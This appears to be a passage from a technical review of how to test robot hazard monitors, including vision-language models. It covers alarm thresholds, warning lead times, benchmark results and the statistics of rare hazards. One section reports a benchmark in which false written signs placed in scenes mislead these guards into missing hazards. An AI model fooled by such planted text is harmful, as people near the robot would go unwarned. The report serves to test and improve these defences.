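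Suppose a model learned those probabilities perfectly and was then used in a home where 4% of instructions are hazardous. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the right boundary would be a log-odds of ln 24, or 3.2. If a miss were 20 times as bad, the boundary would drop by ln 20, or 3.0, to 0.2. The default of 0 would then be almost right, because the error from ignoring how rare hazards are and the error from ignoring how bad misses are would nearly cancel out. They wouldn't cancel out in a home with fewer hazards, or if the ratio of harms were different.

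### When the likeliest label is never "unsafe"

Most classifiers with several labels return the most probable one, so they can miss a rare class every time. Suppose a classifier's probabilities are calibrated on the recordings that Farooq and colleagues used. A frame that looks equally typical of all three classes gets 0.716 for "safe", 0.243 for "potentially unsafe" and 0.041 for "unsafe". The classifier will return "unsafe" only if the frame looks 18 times as typical of unsafe frames as of safe ones, and six times as typical of unsafe frames as of potentially unsafe ones. Blurred or ambiguous images will rarely give such strong evidence. In a two-class example from Collell and colleagues, the rare class has 20% prevalence and a predicted probability of 0.3, so the classifier returns the common class, which has a probability of 0.7. Dividing each probability by the class's prevalence gives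 the rare class the higher score, 1.5 against 0.875.

With three labels and three actions, the cost rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the costs in safe, potentially unsafe and unsafe states are 0, 3 and 20 for driving on; 1, 0 and 5 for slowing down; and 4, 2 and 0 for stopping. If a frame's probabilities for those states are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the expected costs are 5.05 for driving on, 1.45 for slowing down and 2.50 for stopping. The robot should slow down, even though "safe" is the most likely label.

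This effect may have contributed to the near-zero recall that Farooq and colleagues found on unsafe frames. But their VLMs worked from a prompt alone and never learned how rare unsafe frames are in the recordings, so their probabilities need not follow the prevalence. The models may have failed to tell unsafe frames from the rest, which a lower threshold can't fix.

The researchers collected class probabilities for every frame, so a tester can check, without running the models again, whether a lower alarm threshold would help. The tester would rank the frames by their probability of "unsafe" and compute AUROC for unsafe frames against all the others. If AUROC is well above 0.5, lower thresholds would recover some hazards, and the tester can count the false alarms they add. If it is near 0.5, changing the threshold would only trade misses for false alarms at the same rate as random guessing.

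The tester should do this within each recording, and choose the threshold on some recordings before testing it on others. Unsafe frames are eight times as common in the PAL Robotics recordings as in HuRoN, so a model that only recognised the building could get a fairly high AUROC on the pooled frames.

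## Scoring warnings over time

Most of the measures so far score each frame separately. This can be badly misleading for a moving robot, because a hazard lasts many frames. One timely alarm is enough to stop the robot, but an alarm that starts at contact is too late, no matter how many frames the classifier then labels correctly.

Frame-by-frame precision and recall can favor a monitor that gives no advance warning over one that does. Suppose a robot patrols a warehouse for an hour while its monitor classifies ten frames a second. The robot spends 20 seconds pressed against a pallet, and later 2 seconds beside a worker who has stepped into its path, which makes 220 unsafe frames. Monitor A flags all 200 pallet frames, starting at contact, and no others, so its recall is 91% and its precision is 100%. Monitor B flags only the half second that starts 2.5 seconds before each event. Its recall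 is 0%, and all ten frames it flags count as false alarms because the robot is not yet in danger, even though only these alarms give the robot a chance to avoid either event.

### Events, lead time and separate alarms

The remedy is to count dangerous events instead of unsafe frames. An event is an unbroken run of unsafe frames, and event recall is the share of events that the monitor warns of in time. Lead time is the time between a warning and the start of the event, and the tester has to state how much is enough. If a warning needs at least two seconds of lead time, Monitor A's event recall is 0 out of 2 and Monitor B's is 2 out of 2.

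A monitor that warns constantly has perfect event recall, so event recall needs to be paired with a measure of false alarms. False alarms per hour is the number of separate alarms not followed by a dangerous event, divided by the hours of operation. Unlike the false-alarm rate, it does not depend on how many frames the monitor judges each second.

Counting separate alarms requires a rule for when one alarm ends and the next begins, such as merging flagged frames that are less than two seconds apart. Under that rule, an alarm that sounds continuously for an hour counts as a single alarm. Reporting the share of time spent in alarm accounts for its duration.

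### How early a warning has to be

Farooq and colleagues define the minimum useful lead time as

reaction time + braking time + safety margin

where braking time is the robot's speed divided by its deceleration. A robot moving at 1 m/s that sheds 0.5 m/s every second takes 2 seconds to stop. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a margin of 0.5 seconds, it needs 3 seconds of warning. At 0.5 m/s, it needs only 2.

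For a stationary obstacle, this formula leaves more room than its stated margin. A robot that brakes evenly from 1 m/s covers 1 metre in those 2 seconds, half the distance it would cover at full speed. If the obstacle is 3 seconds away at full speed, the robot therefore stops 1.5 metres short of it, although the stated margin is worth only 0.5 metres. A person walking towards the robot uses up some of that extra metre while it brakes.

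A warning can also come too early to be informative, since almost any monitor will give some warning in the minutes before an event. Farooq and colleagues therefore set an upper limit on lead time. They count a warning as actionable if its lead time is between the minimum and the minimum plus an allowance, which they vary from 1 to 5 seconds. Warnings with longer lead times are too early, and those with shorter ones are too late. An event counts as missed if no warning comes before it starts.

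### Warnings before 86 unsafe events

The navigation recordings contain 86 unsafe events. Farooq and colleagues selected 24 of their 96 configurations by classification results, before looking at any warning times, and tested the warnings from those 24. Of these, 17 use InternVL and 7 use Qwen. They call the share of events with any warning beforehand "warning coverage", which is event recall under the loosest possible rule. The table shows five of the 24 configurations, with the number of events out of 86 in each column.

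| Configuration | Any warning beforehand | Actionable, 1 s allowance | Actionable, 5 s allowance | Too early, 5 s allowance | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 frames | 79 | 9 | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 frames | 84 | 6 | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| InternVL, 30 frames and sensors | 84 | 5 | 17 | 51 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 frames and sensors | 78 | 7 | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |
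| Qwen, 32 frames and sensors | 66 | 6 | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |

The best coverage was 84 of 86 events (98%). But no configuration gave more than 19 actionable warnings (22%), even with the widest allowance, and most other warnings came too early. The Qwen configuration in the last row had the best Macro-F1 in the study, yet it gave no warning before 20 of the events.

A "potentially unsafe" label counts as a warning, so coverage could be 98% even though no configuration recognised more than about 1% of unsafe frames. InternVL could warn of 84 events without labelling any frame "unsafe". Farooq and colleagues conclude that a model can detect developing danger even if it fails to recognise the dangerous state itself, and that the earlier label is more useful for prevention.

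That conclusion depends on how often the models warned when nothing happened. The paper scores only the unsafe events, so a program that labels every frame "potentially unsafe" would have a coverage of 86 out of 86. The paper does not report how many warnings were not followed by an event, or how many false alarms the models raised per hour.

InternVL with 6 frames has a published accuracy of 54.29% across all frames, so it mislabelled about 15,960. Only 9,916 frames are potentially unsafe or unsafe, so at least 6,000 of the errors must be warnings on safe frames, which is 24% of all safe frames. The same calculation for the 2-frame version gives at least 1,900 safe frames, or 8%. A model that flags a quarter of safe frames will often have flagged one shortly before an event by luck. Farooq and colleagues could measure this effect by scoring a program that assigns the same number of warning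 labels at random.

The count of actionable warnings is harder to inflate, because a program that warns from the first frame would be too early for nearly every event. But the count may understate what the models can do. The paper does not specify which warning sets the lead time when a model gives several, though the many "too early" results suggest it is the first. A warning that starts ten seconds ahead and stays on until the event would then count as too early, even though a robot could have slowed down at any point during the warning.

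A model that labels every frame correctly could still fail this test, because the labels depend only on distance and not on how fast it is shrinking. In the HuRoN recordings, a frame is "potentially unsafe" when the nearest pedestrian is between 0.6 and 1.2 m away. If the gap closes at 0.5 m/s, the robot passes through that band in 1.2 seconds, so the correct label comes too late for the robot that needs 2 seconds of warning. If the robot instead follows someone at 1 m for a minute before closing in, the correct label comes a minute ahead and counts as too early.

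### When an early alarm scores nothing

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) includes the timing of the alarm in its main score. The benchmark has 438 videos of household robots about to cause harm, for example by putting a sealed container in a microwave. The researchers drew the hazards from a language model's suggestions and American hospital injury records, then made the videos with a video generator and a physics simulator.

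Annotators marked four moments in each video:

- intent onset, when the robot's movement first visibly heads towards danger
- the intervention deadline, 0.2 seconds before the point of no return
- the point of no return, after which harm is very likely
- impact

An alarm between intent onset and the deadline scores 100 points. The published totals fit a scale that gives 50 points for an alarm between the deadline and the point of no return, 25 for one between the point of no return and impact, and 0 for an alarm before intent onset, an alarm after impact, or no alarm. The weighted safety score is the average over all videos. A program that always warns immediately and one that never warns would both score close to 0, so this score is an improvement on plain coverage.

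The detection rate is the share of videos in which the model raised an alarm at any time. "Effective warning precision" is the share of those alarms that came between intent onset and impact. The table gives both for seven of the 17 systems tested. It also gives the share of all videos in which the alarm came before intent onset and the share in which it came in the 100-point window.

| System | Detection rate | Alarms between intent and impact | Alarm before intent | Alarm in 100-point window | Weighted score |
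|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97.0% | 38.4% | 53.9% | 22.2% | 28.4 |
| HD-Guard | 86.5% | 49.3% | 24.9% | 15.1% | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.0% | 40.0% | 47.0% | 18.0% | 24.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.1% | 43.8% | 37.9% | 13.9% | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.6% | 25.1% | 66.9% | 14.8% | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 51.4% | 65.8% | 10.7% | 7.3% | 16.3 |
| VITA-1.5 | 88.8% | 10.5% | 76.7% | 7.5% | 8.3 |

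InternVL3.5-8B detected 97% of the hazards, but its alarm fell in the best window in only 22% of videos. Claude Opus 4.1 detected nearly as many but raised the alarm too early in two thirds of them. Qwen3-VL-4B had the highest share of alarms between intent and impact, partly because it raised few alarms. About half of those came after the point of no return, so calling them "effective" overstates their usefulness.

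The detection rate also seems to include alarms raised after the harm is done. HD-Guard's detection rate of 86.5% and its share of missed hazards, 32.2%, add up to 118.7%. An alarm after impact probably counts as both a detection and a miss, which would apply to about 19% of its videos.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the top-scoring models are impractical because their many premature alarms would cause too many needless stops. In one of their examples, though, it is debatable whether the alarm was premature. A robot is about to drop frozen food into hot oil. Annotators put intent onset at 3.6 seconds and the point of no return at 4.0, so the 100-point window lasts 0.2 seconds. InternVL3.5-8B raised the alarm at 2.0 seconds, predicting that the robot might drop the food, and an alarm that early scores nothing. HD-Guard stopped the robot at 4.12 seconds, when the oil was already splashing.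 On the scale above, a stop just after the point of no return scores 25 points, although only the earlier stop would have prevented the splash.

The researchers defend the scoring on the grounds that the movement was still ambiguous at 2.0 seconds. A model that stops a robot for carrying food near a pan would also stop it on the many occasions when it puts the food on a plate. This is a fair point, but the benchmark can't test it because all 438 videos contain a hazard. Its "false alarms" are all early alarms about something that did go wrong, so they don't show how often a model would interrupt a robot that was doing nothing dangerous. The timing of intent onset is also uncertain, since two annotators working separately placed it 1.1 seconds apart on average, before the researchers settled disagreements.

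The scores overstate a robot's real chances of being warned in time because they leave out computing time. Most of the models saw the video in two-second windows and reported a time inside the window. The score uses that time, but a working robot would receive the answer only after the window had ended and the model had finished. HD-Guard, the researchers' own system, reduces the delay by having a small model watch continuously and pass doubtful scenes to a larger one. Its average delay is still 3.1 seconds, compared with 6.25 for a large model alone. With a 3.1-second wait for the monitor, the minimum useful lead time in the braking example would rise from 3 seconds to 5.6.

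In another video, a robot watering a plant spills water on a radio at 2.60 seconds. HD-Guard raised the alarm at 2.33 seconds, which was in time by the benchmark's definition. Because of delays elsewhere in the system, the robot didn't stop until 3.89 seconds, more than a second after the spill.

### Routine activity that looks alarming

Panpatil and colleagues include the harmless cases that *HomeSafe-Bench* lacks. Their benchmark, from mid-2026, has 1,200 five-second scenarios in homes and factories, which a video generator rendered from a humanoid robot's point of view. Each clip has a safety label for every half second. The main part has 200 clips of each of four kinds:

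- plainly safe activity
- safe activity that looks alarming, such as a robot passing a wet-floor sign on a path that avoids the wet area
- obvious hazards, such as a robot arm moving straight at a worker's hand
- hazards that depend on context, such as a robot whose marked "safe path" crosses a spill

Many scenarios come in sets that differ in one visible detail. In one set, a robot chops vegetables while a person's hand stays beside the cutting board, briefly enters the edge of the blade's reach, or clearly crosses the blade's path. A guard that reacts the same way to any knife gets at least one of these scenarios wrong.

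Of the 8,000 half-second steps in the main part, 73.7% are safe. Of the 400 unsafe clips, 71% begin with a safe step, and the median hazard begins in the fourth step. The guard judges each step without seeing later ones, which is closer to a robot's situation than judging a finished video.

The researchers compare the guard's first alarm with the step in which the hazard begins. They count an alarm in that step or the next as caught, an earlier one as premature and a later one as late. For the navigation robots, by contrast, a well-timed warning had to come seconds before the event. Here the hazard begins when the visible situation could cause harm, which may be well before anyone gets hurt or only an instant before. A high caught rate therefore shows that a guard reacts promptly to visible danger, but not whether the robot could still have stopped.

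Panpatil and colleagues tested ten VLMs and found that they often flagged a video containing a hazard but missed the hazardous moments within it, especially when the danger depended on context. Part of this gap arises because a video counts as flagged if the model raises an alarm on any of its ten steps. A program that flagged each step at random with 10% probability would flag 65% of all videos (1 − 0.9¹⁰), hazardous or not, but catch only 10% of the hazardous steps. The same effect inflates event recall when it accepts a warning at any time over a long period.

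The false-alarm rate on safe videos reveals such a program, and a tester can convert that rate into an approximate number of false alarms per hour. An hour contains 720 five-second clips, so a guard that raises a false alarm on 1% of safe clips would interrupt the robot about seven times an hour if the clips resembled ordinary work. Half of the safe clips in the main part are designed to look alarming, so the rate in an ordinary kitchen should be lower.

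The remaining 400 scenarios test whether written signs mislead the guards. Each of the 200 pairs shows the same physical scene with a true sign in one clip and a false sign in the other. In one pair, a cat sits in a running microwave, and a sticker either describes the machine's state correctly or says "not functional". False signs made all ten models worse, and the most vulnerable missed up to a third of the hazards. Some models that seemed to resist the signs also raised alarms on safe scenes, and the clips with true signs showed that this apparent resistance could come from warning about nearly everything.

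Twenty real videos gave similar rankings of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.87 for missed hazards and 0.94 for spotting misleading signs. That is encouraging, but 20 videos is a small sample, and the error rates could differ even if the rankings are similar.

### Collisions now and collisions about to happen

TouchSafeBench, a benchmark from May 2026, separates recognising a collision from predicting one, using the same simulated scenes for both. *HomeSafe-Bench* combines the two in one score. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* describes TouchSafeBench's 2,940 simulated episodes, in which a robot shares rooms with a walking person. The simulator records every contact, so nobody has to judge from the pictures whether the robot touched something.

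In the recognition test, a model sees three moments from an episode and decides whether the robot is currently safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the prediction test, it decides whether either kind of collision is about to happen. Each test has 450 clips, 150 per answer. Some of the safe clips are near misses, in which the person is within 1.5 m but no collision follows.

Among the models, GPT-5.5 with extra camera views had the best Macro-F1 for recognition (56.2%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro with colour-coded depth images had the best for prediction (51.2%). A human expert with the extra views reached 74.1% for recognition and 75.3% for prediction. The models' best scores on the two tasks are close, but the models made very different errors on each. The table shows the average share of correct answers across the models and inputs tested.

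| What the clip shows | Recognising the current state | Predicting a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, easy case | 76% | 39% |
| Safe, near miss | 79% | 44% |
| Collision with the person | 39% | 57% |
| Collision with the surroundings | 21% | 34% |

The models caught more collisions when predicting them than when recognising them, but they also raised many more false alarms. They mostly answered that the robot was safe when asked about the present, but mostly warned when asked about the next moment. This looks more like a lower threshold for warning than better foresight. In the navigation results, models also rarely recognised the dangerous state but warned before most events, so those warnings may have come with many false alarms too.

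With the extra camera views, GPT-5.5 warned on 74% of near misses in the prediction test, compared with 22% for the human expert. Replacing the camera images with a map of the robot's and the person's paths cut GPT-5.5's warning rate on near misses to 34% and raised its Macro-F1 for prediction from 47.5% to 50.7%. But its Macro-F1 for recognition fell from 56.2% to 37.3%, since a map of paths shows little about whether the robot is touching a table. A developer who picked the input by its recognition score would choose the camera images and get more than twice as many warnings on near misses.

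Collisions with furniture and walls were the hardest to catch in both tests. When models failed to predict one, they warned about a person instead about half the time. Their written reasons suggest that seeing a person prompted the warning even when the robot was heading for the furniture.

The clips of imminent collisions with a person end 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before contact, and those of collisions with the surroundings end at most about one second before. The robot in the braking example slows by 0.5 m/s every second, so even if the model answered instantly, it could lose at most 0.33 m/s in 0.67 seconds and would still hit the person at about two thirds of its original speed. Correct answers in this test show that a model can recognise an approach, but a robot moving at 1 m/s would need the same answer seconds earlier to stop in time.

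The developers repeated a simpler version of both tests with GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a robot among walking people, where "danger" meant coming within 1 m. The model correctly judged whether there was danger at present in 26 of 50 clips, no better than guessing, and whether there would be danger in the future in 33 of 50. Its answers almost always followed from its own estimates of distance or movement, but those estimates were poor. In six of the 20 frames where the person was more than 2 m away, it placed the person within 1 m. It may have done better at prediction because the frames in that test were half a second apart instead of a tenth, which made the approach easier to see, but a difference of seven clips could also be chance.

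## How many hazards a test needs, and how they are labelled

Recall is measured only on the hazards in a test, so a test with few hazards gives only a rough estimate of recall, however many frames it has. Adding safe frames improves only the estimate of the false-alarm rate.

### Exact intervals and the rule for zero misses

Suppose a classifier's true recall is *r* and the test contains *n* independent hazards. The number it catches follows the binomial distribution, so the probability of catching exactly *k* of them is

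(*n* choose *k*) × *r*^k × (1 − *r*)^(n − k)

The lower end of a 95% exact interval (also called a Clopper–Pearson interval) is the value of *r* at which the probability of catching *k* or more hazards is 2.5%. The upper end is the value at which the probability of catching *k* or fewer is 2.5%.

InternVL gave some warning before 84 of the 86 unsafe events in the navigation recordings, and the interval for that result runs from 91.9% to 99.7%. The table gives intervals for this and four other results from earlier sections.

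| Result | Count | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, any warning before an unsafe event | 84 of 86 | 97.7% | 91.9% to 99.7% |
| InternVL, actionable warnings, 5 s allowance | 19 of 86 | 22.1% | 14% to 32% |
| Best recall on unsafe frames, any configuration | 15 of 1,419 | 1.1% | 0.6% to 1.7% |
| Small laboratory model, real hazards, before training | 1 of 13 | 8% | 0.2% to 36% |
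| The same model after training | 7 of 13 | 54% | 25% to 81% |

The training may have made a difference even though the last two intervals overlap, because both versions judged the same 13 photographs. If the trained model still caught the one it had caught before, six photographs went from missed to caught and none went the other way. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time.

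Simpler formulas exist, such as the Wilson interval. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which designs safety filters for agents with unreliable perception, uses the exact interval instead because the Wilson interval can be too narrow, especially near 0% and 100%. This matters here because a useful hazard classifier has a recall near 100%. The paper also computes a separate interval for each true state, from the number of samples that truly belong to that state.

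The arithmetic is easiest when a classifier misses nothing. It catches all *n* hazards with probability *r*^n. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest recall that the result supports with 95% confidence:

*r* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a classifier catches all 59 hazards in a test, the lower 95% confidence bound on its recall is 95.05%. If it catches all 299 in a larger test, the bound is 99.0%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the same rule for failures. After *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. The exact formula gives 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. Every miss raises the number of hazards the test needs to show the same recall.

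| Recall to support with 95% confidence | Hazards needed, no misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A robot that encounters one hazard a week would take more than a year to encounter 59 and nearly six years to encounter 299.

The rule holds only if the developer finalized the classifier before seeing the test hazards. If the developer corrects each miss and retests on the same 59 hazards until the classifier catches them all, the result shows very little. Choosing the best of several configurations causes a milder form of the same problem. The 84 of 86 was the highest coverage among 24 configurations, so some of it is probably luck, and a fair estimate would need new recordings.

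Comparing two classifiers takes even more data. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per system, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing a recall of 60% from one of 70% likewise takes about 356 hazards per classifier, although testing both classifiers on the same hazards usually reduces that number.

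### Frames from the same recording

The exact interval assumes that each hazard is an independent trial. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned control policies, meets this assumption in simulation by starting every episode from a newly drawn state, with new random disturbances and nothing carried over from the previous episode.

Neighbouring video frames are not independent. When a model in the navigation test received 32 frames of history, two consecutive inputs shared 31 images. The labels overlap too, because the PAL Robotics labels use the closest laser reading over two seconds. A model that misses one frame of a near-collision will probably miss the next.

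Frames from the same recording also share a building, a camera and lighting. Of the 1,419 unsafe frames that Farooq and colleagues used, 962 come from the three PAL Robotics recordings. The study's unsafe-class recall therefore mostly measures performance on three trips by one type of robot. The interval of 0.6% to 1.7% in the table is calculated as if the 1,419 frames were separate hazards, so it is certainly too narrow.

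Statisticians estimate the loss with a simple formula. Suppose each recording contributes *m* unsafe frames, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the classifier's results on two frames of the same recording. Then *n* frames carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. The PAL Robotics recordings average about 321 unsafe frames each. Even if *ρ* were only 0.1, their 962 frames would be worth about 29 independent hazards.

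Counting events instead of frames removes most of the overlap between neighbours, but events are still not fully independent. If a robot's distance to a wall wavers around the cut-off for a minute, that one situation can produce several events.

#### Scoring by recording

One solution is to compute a score for each recording and treat the recording as the unit of analysis. Farooq and colleagues did this for their significance tests, which compare 25 pairs of scores instead of 34,912 pairs of frames. In these tests, adding sensor readings did not significantly change Qwen's Macro-F1 at any history length. The four-point gain from sensor readings on the pooled frames may come from a few long recordings.

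Scoring by recording has its own drawbacks. Recall is undefined for a recording with no hazards. Each recording also counts equally no matter how many hazards it contains, so the HuRoN recordings make up 60% of the units but contain 15% of the unsafe frames.

#### Resampling whole recordings

The other solution keeps the pooled recall but computes its uncertainty from whole recordings. The tester randomly draws as many recordings as the test contains, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. They compute recall on the frames of that draw, repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

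Suppose ten recordings contain ten unsafe frames each, and a classifier catches all of them in eight recordings and none in the other two. Its recall is 80%. Treating the frames as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 87%. Resampling whole recordings gives 50% to 100%, close to the exact interval for eight successes in ten trials (44% to 97%).

Resampling doesn't help much when a handful of recordings contain most of the hazards. If a tester resampled the 25 navigation recordings, about 4% of the draws would contain none of the three from PAL Robotics, and others would contain the same one three or four times. The interval would be wide and unstable, and the tester could not tell from three recordings how much a fourth would differ. Resampling also fails when a classifier misses nothing, because every draw gives a recall of 100%. In that case, it is better to apply the zero-miss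 rule to the number of independent events or recordings.

### Where the hazards in a test come from

Waiting for rare hazards to occur is slow, so most testers use some method to get more of them. Every method changes what the hazards are like as well as how many there are.

Researchers can cause hazards on purpose. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) tested detectors on 320 failed attempts, some of them induced, and 80 successful ones. But researchers can only induce failures they have thought of. In staged scenes with people, an actor who steps in front of a robot knows it is there, and nobody stages the crash itself.

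Researchers can also collect more failures by making the task harder. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that reads the activations of a robot's control model. The two control models rarely failed on a standard set of simulated tasks, so the researchers partly blocked the main camera in half of each model's 500 attempts. The models then failed in 110 and 169 attempts. The blocked camera presumably caused some of those failures, and a monitor could score well on them by recognising the blockage, which would not help it detect other hazards, such as a slippery cup.

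Simulators can produce any number of collisions and record each contact exactly, but their images lack the glare, dirt and motion blur of a working camera unless the developers add them. Image and video generators can depict hazards that nobody would stage. *SAVeS* (Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem, 2026) uses synthetic scenes in which an instruction to put the items on the counter into a glass jar is harmless when the items are sweets, but dangerous when they are laundry detergent pods and the jar is labelled for children.

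There is no standard way to correct for the difference between generated and real images, because models can do better on either kind. The models in the household test of paired instructions did much better on real photographs than on generated scenes, while the largest model tested with the guard *EMBGUARD* did much worse on real scenes.

Testers can also pick hazards out of long real recordings and discard most of the safe footage. The images are genuine, but which hazards end up in the test depends on how the tester searched for them. A tester who searches for moments when the bumper fired or an operator pressed stop will miss close calls that nobody noticed. Copying the same hazards several times adds no information.

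### Reweighting to ordinary work

The tester has to translate results from an enriched test to a site where hazards are rare. Recall carries over if the hazards in the test resemble those at the site. If the test mixes kinds of hazard in different proportions from the site, the tester can weight each kind's recall by that kind's share of the site's hazards.

A classifier's overall recall depends on the mix of hazards in the test. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) reports that a small camera-based detector, at one alarm setting, caught 99.6% of the images with both fire and smoke, 95.4% of those with fire only and 91.8% of those with smoke only. Its recall on the whole test was about 95%. At a site where 80% of the dangerous images show only smoke and the other two kinds make up 10% each, its recall would be 0.8 × 91.8 + 0.1 × 95.4 + 0.1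 × 99.6, or about 93%.

Precision and the Brier score from the test don't carry over to a site where hazards have a different prevalence, but the tester can recompute them for that site. The tester can calculate precision from the site's prevalence, recall and the false-alarm rate, and the Brier score by averaging its values on unsafe and safe cases, weighted by the site's prevalence. The model's probabilities need to be corrected for that prevalence first. Otherwise, the recomputed Brier score mostly measures how far a model trained on balanced data overstates danger.

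When hazards are rare, a small error in the measured false-alarm rate makes the recomputed precision very uncertain. Suppose a classifier with 90% recall raises five false alarms on 500 safe clips. Its measured false-alarm rate is 1%, with an exact interval of 0.3% to 2.3%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the precision is about 8%, but values from about 4% to 22% are consistent with the data. A test meant to predict precision in ordinary work therefore needs thousands of safe cases as well as enough hazards.

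### What counts as unsafe

The number of hazards also depends on who or what labels them. In the navigation recordings, the cut-off for "unsafe" is 0.35, 0.5 or 0.6 m, depending on the dataset. Farooq and colleagues chose 0.35 m with the size of the PAL Robotics robot in mind, and note that other cut-offs could change both the share of each class and the measured performance.

| Distance to the nearest obstacle | Frames | Frames the classifier flags |
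|---|---|---|
| Under 0.35 m | 10 | 8 |
| 0.35 to 0.5 m | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 m | 30 | 9 |
| Over 0.6 m | 940 | 47 |

The classifier flags 74 frames in all, and only the definition of "unsafe" changes between the rows below.

| Cut-off for "unsafe" | Prevalence | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 m | 1% | 80% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 m | 3% | 60% | 24.3% | 5.8% |
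| 0.6 m | 6% | 45% | 36.5% | 5.0% |

Widening the definition makes hazards six times as common. Recall falls because the added frames are harder to recognise, while precision rises because some false alarms become hits. A developer can raise recall by narrowing the definition, so a published recall should come with the cut-off. Farooq and colleagues acknowledge that their labels mainly cover closeness and contact and may miss other hazards.

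#### Human annotators and language-model judges

People can label hazards that no sensor detects, but they disagree, especially about timing, as the annotators of the household-robot videos did. The surgical-robot study averages three annotators' onset times. Averaging smooths out small differences but can give a time that nobody chose. If two annotators pick 2.0 and 2.2 seconds and the third picks 6.0, the average is 3.4 and the median is 2.2.

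Errors in the labelled failure times can change which detector scores higher. Podolinsky and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash to watch each failed attempt and mark the earliest moment when the mistake becomes apparent, for about one cent per failure. They then made early detection easier by moving every failure time later, without retraining anything. On one simulated benchmark, a two-second shift raised their monitor's early-detection score on new tasks by a little over two points and that of a version of *SAFE* by up to four, but the ranking stayed the same. On the real robot, where their monitor led by less than one point, a one-second shift put *SAFE* ahead.

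Language models also judge written answers. Hinojosa and colleagues use one to compare each answer with the true hazard and sort it into one of five groups: a refusal without a reason, a correctly named risk, a wrongly named risk, a plan that ignores the danger, or a failure to understand the scene. One of their measures counts any refusal or warning on a dangerous scene as a success, while a stricter one counts only a correctly named risk. A model that refuses to fill the jar because the glass might break, when that is not the true hazard, gets credit only on the first measure.

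A judge's own errors limit what a test can establish. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and also accepts 10% of wrong ones. A model that names 99% of hazards correctly will appear to name 94%, and one that names none will appear to name 10%. If the tester measures the judge's two error rates against human labels, the true share is

(observed share − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10)

Labelling errors distort results most for rare classes. If 100 of 10,000 frames are unsafe and 1% of the safe ones are wrongly labelled unsafe, 99 safe frames join the 100 real hazards. A perfect classifier would then appear to have a recall of about 50%. Some labelling errors are matters of opinion. In Sandireddy's study, a detector missed an image of the white plume from a power station's cooling towers, which the dataset labels as smoke.

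### Thresholds that guarantee a recall

The exact interval measures recall after somebody has chosen the alarm threshold. A tester can also use held-out hazards to choose a threshold that guarantees a recall, using a method called conformal prediction. To miss at most a share *α* of hazards, the tester sorts the danger scores of *n* held-out hazards from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest, where

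*k* = *α*(*n* + 1), rounded down

The proof assumes that a new hazard is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every order of the *n* + 1 hazards is equally likely. The new hazard's score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks, so it falls below the *k*-th lowest held-out score with a probability of at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at most *α*. The proof does not require the scores to be calibrated. The guarantee is the same for a bad classifier as for a good one, but the bad one raises more false alarms.

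A 5% target miss rate needs at least 19 hazards. With 18, *k* is 0 and the system has to raise an alarm on everything. With 19, the threshold is the lowest score among them. The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 19 hazards the tester might have drawn. For a particular set, the true miss rate exceeds 5% with probability 0.95^19, or 38%. Using the lowest score among 59 hazards cuts that probability to 0.95^59, just under 5%. This is the same as the zero-miss rule.

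Sandireddy applied the method to two public fire detectors on 4,306 test images. At the common fixed threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. He then split the images at random 200 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing on the other. With a target miss rate of 5%, the detectors missed 4.8% and 4.9% on average and raised false alarms on 2.3% and 1.4% of harmless images. A target of 1% increased the false alarms to 9.2% and 6.9%. For some fires the detector found nothing, so no useful threshold could catch them.

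The guarantee covers hazards as a whole, not each kind. At the 5% target, both detectors missed more than 8% of the smoke-only images, which matters because faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire. A tester with enough hazards of each kind could set a separate threshold for each.

#### A robot monitor with two guarantees

Many robot monitors guarantee only that the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen level, because their developers set the threshold on successful runs. *SAFE* and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, both set it this way. A detector could miss every failure and still meet this guarantee.

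Podolinsky and colleagues guarantee both the false-alarm rate and the early recall of their monitor, VLA-TuG. It detects task failures, which are not always dangerous, but the method would work the same way for hazards. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful attempts with at least one alarm. Early recall is the share of failed attempts in which the first alarm comes no later than the failure. An alarm at the moment of failure counts, so a robot may not have time to stop even when early recall is high.

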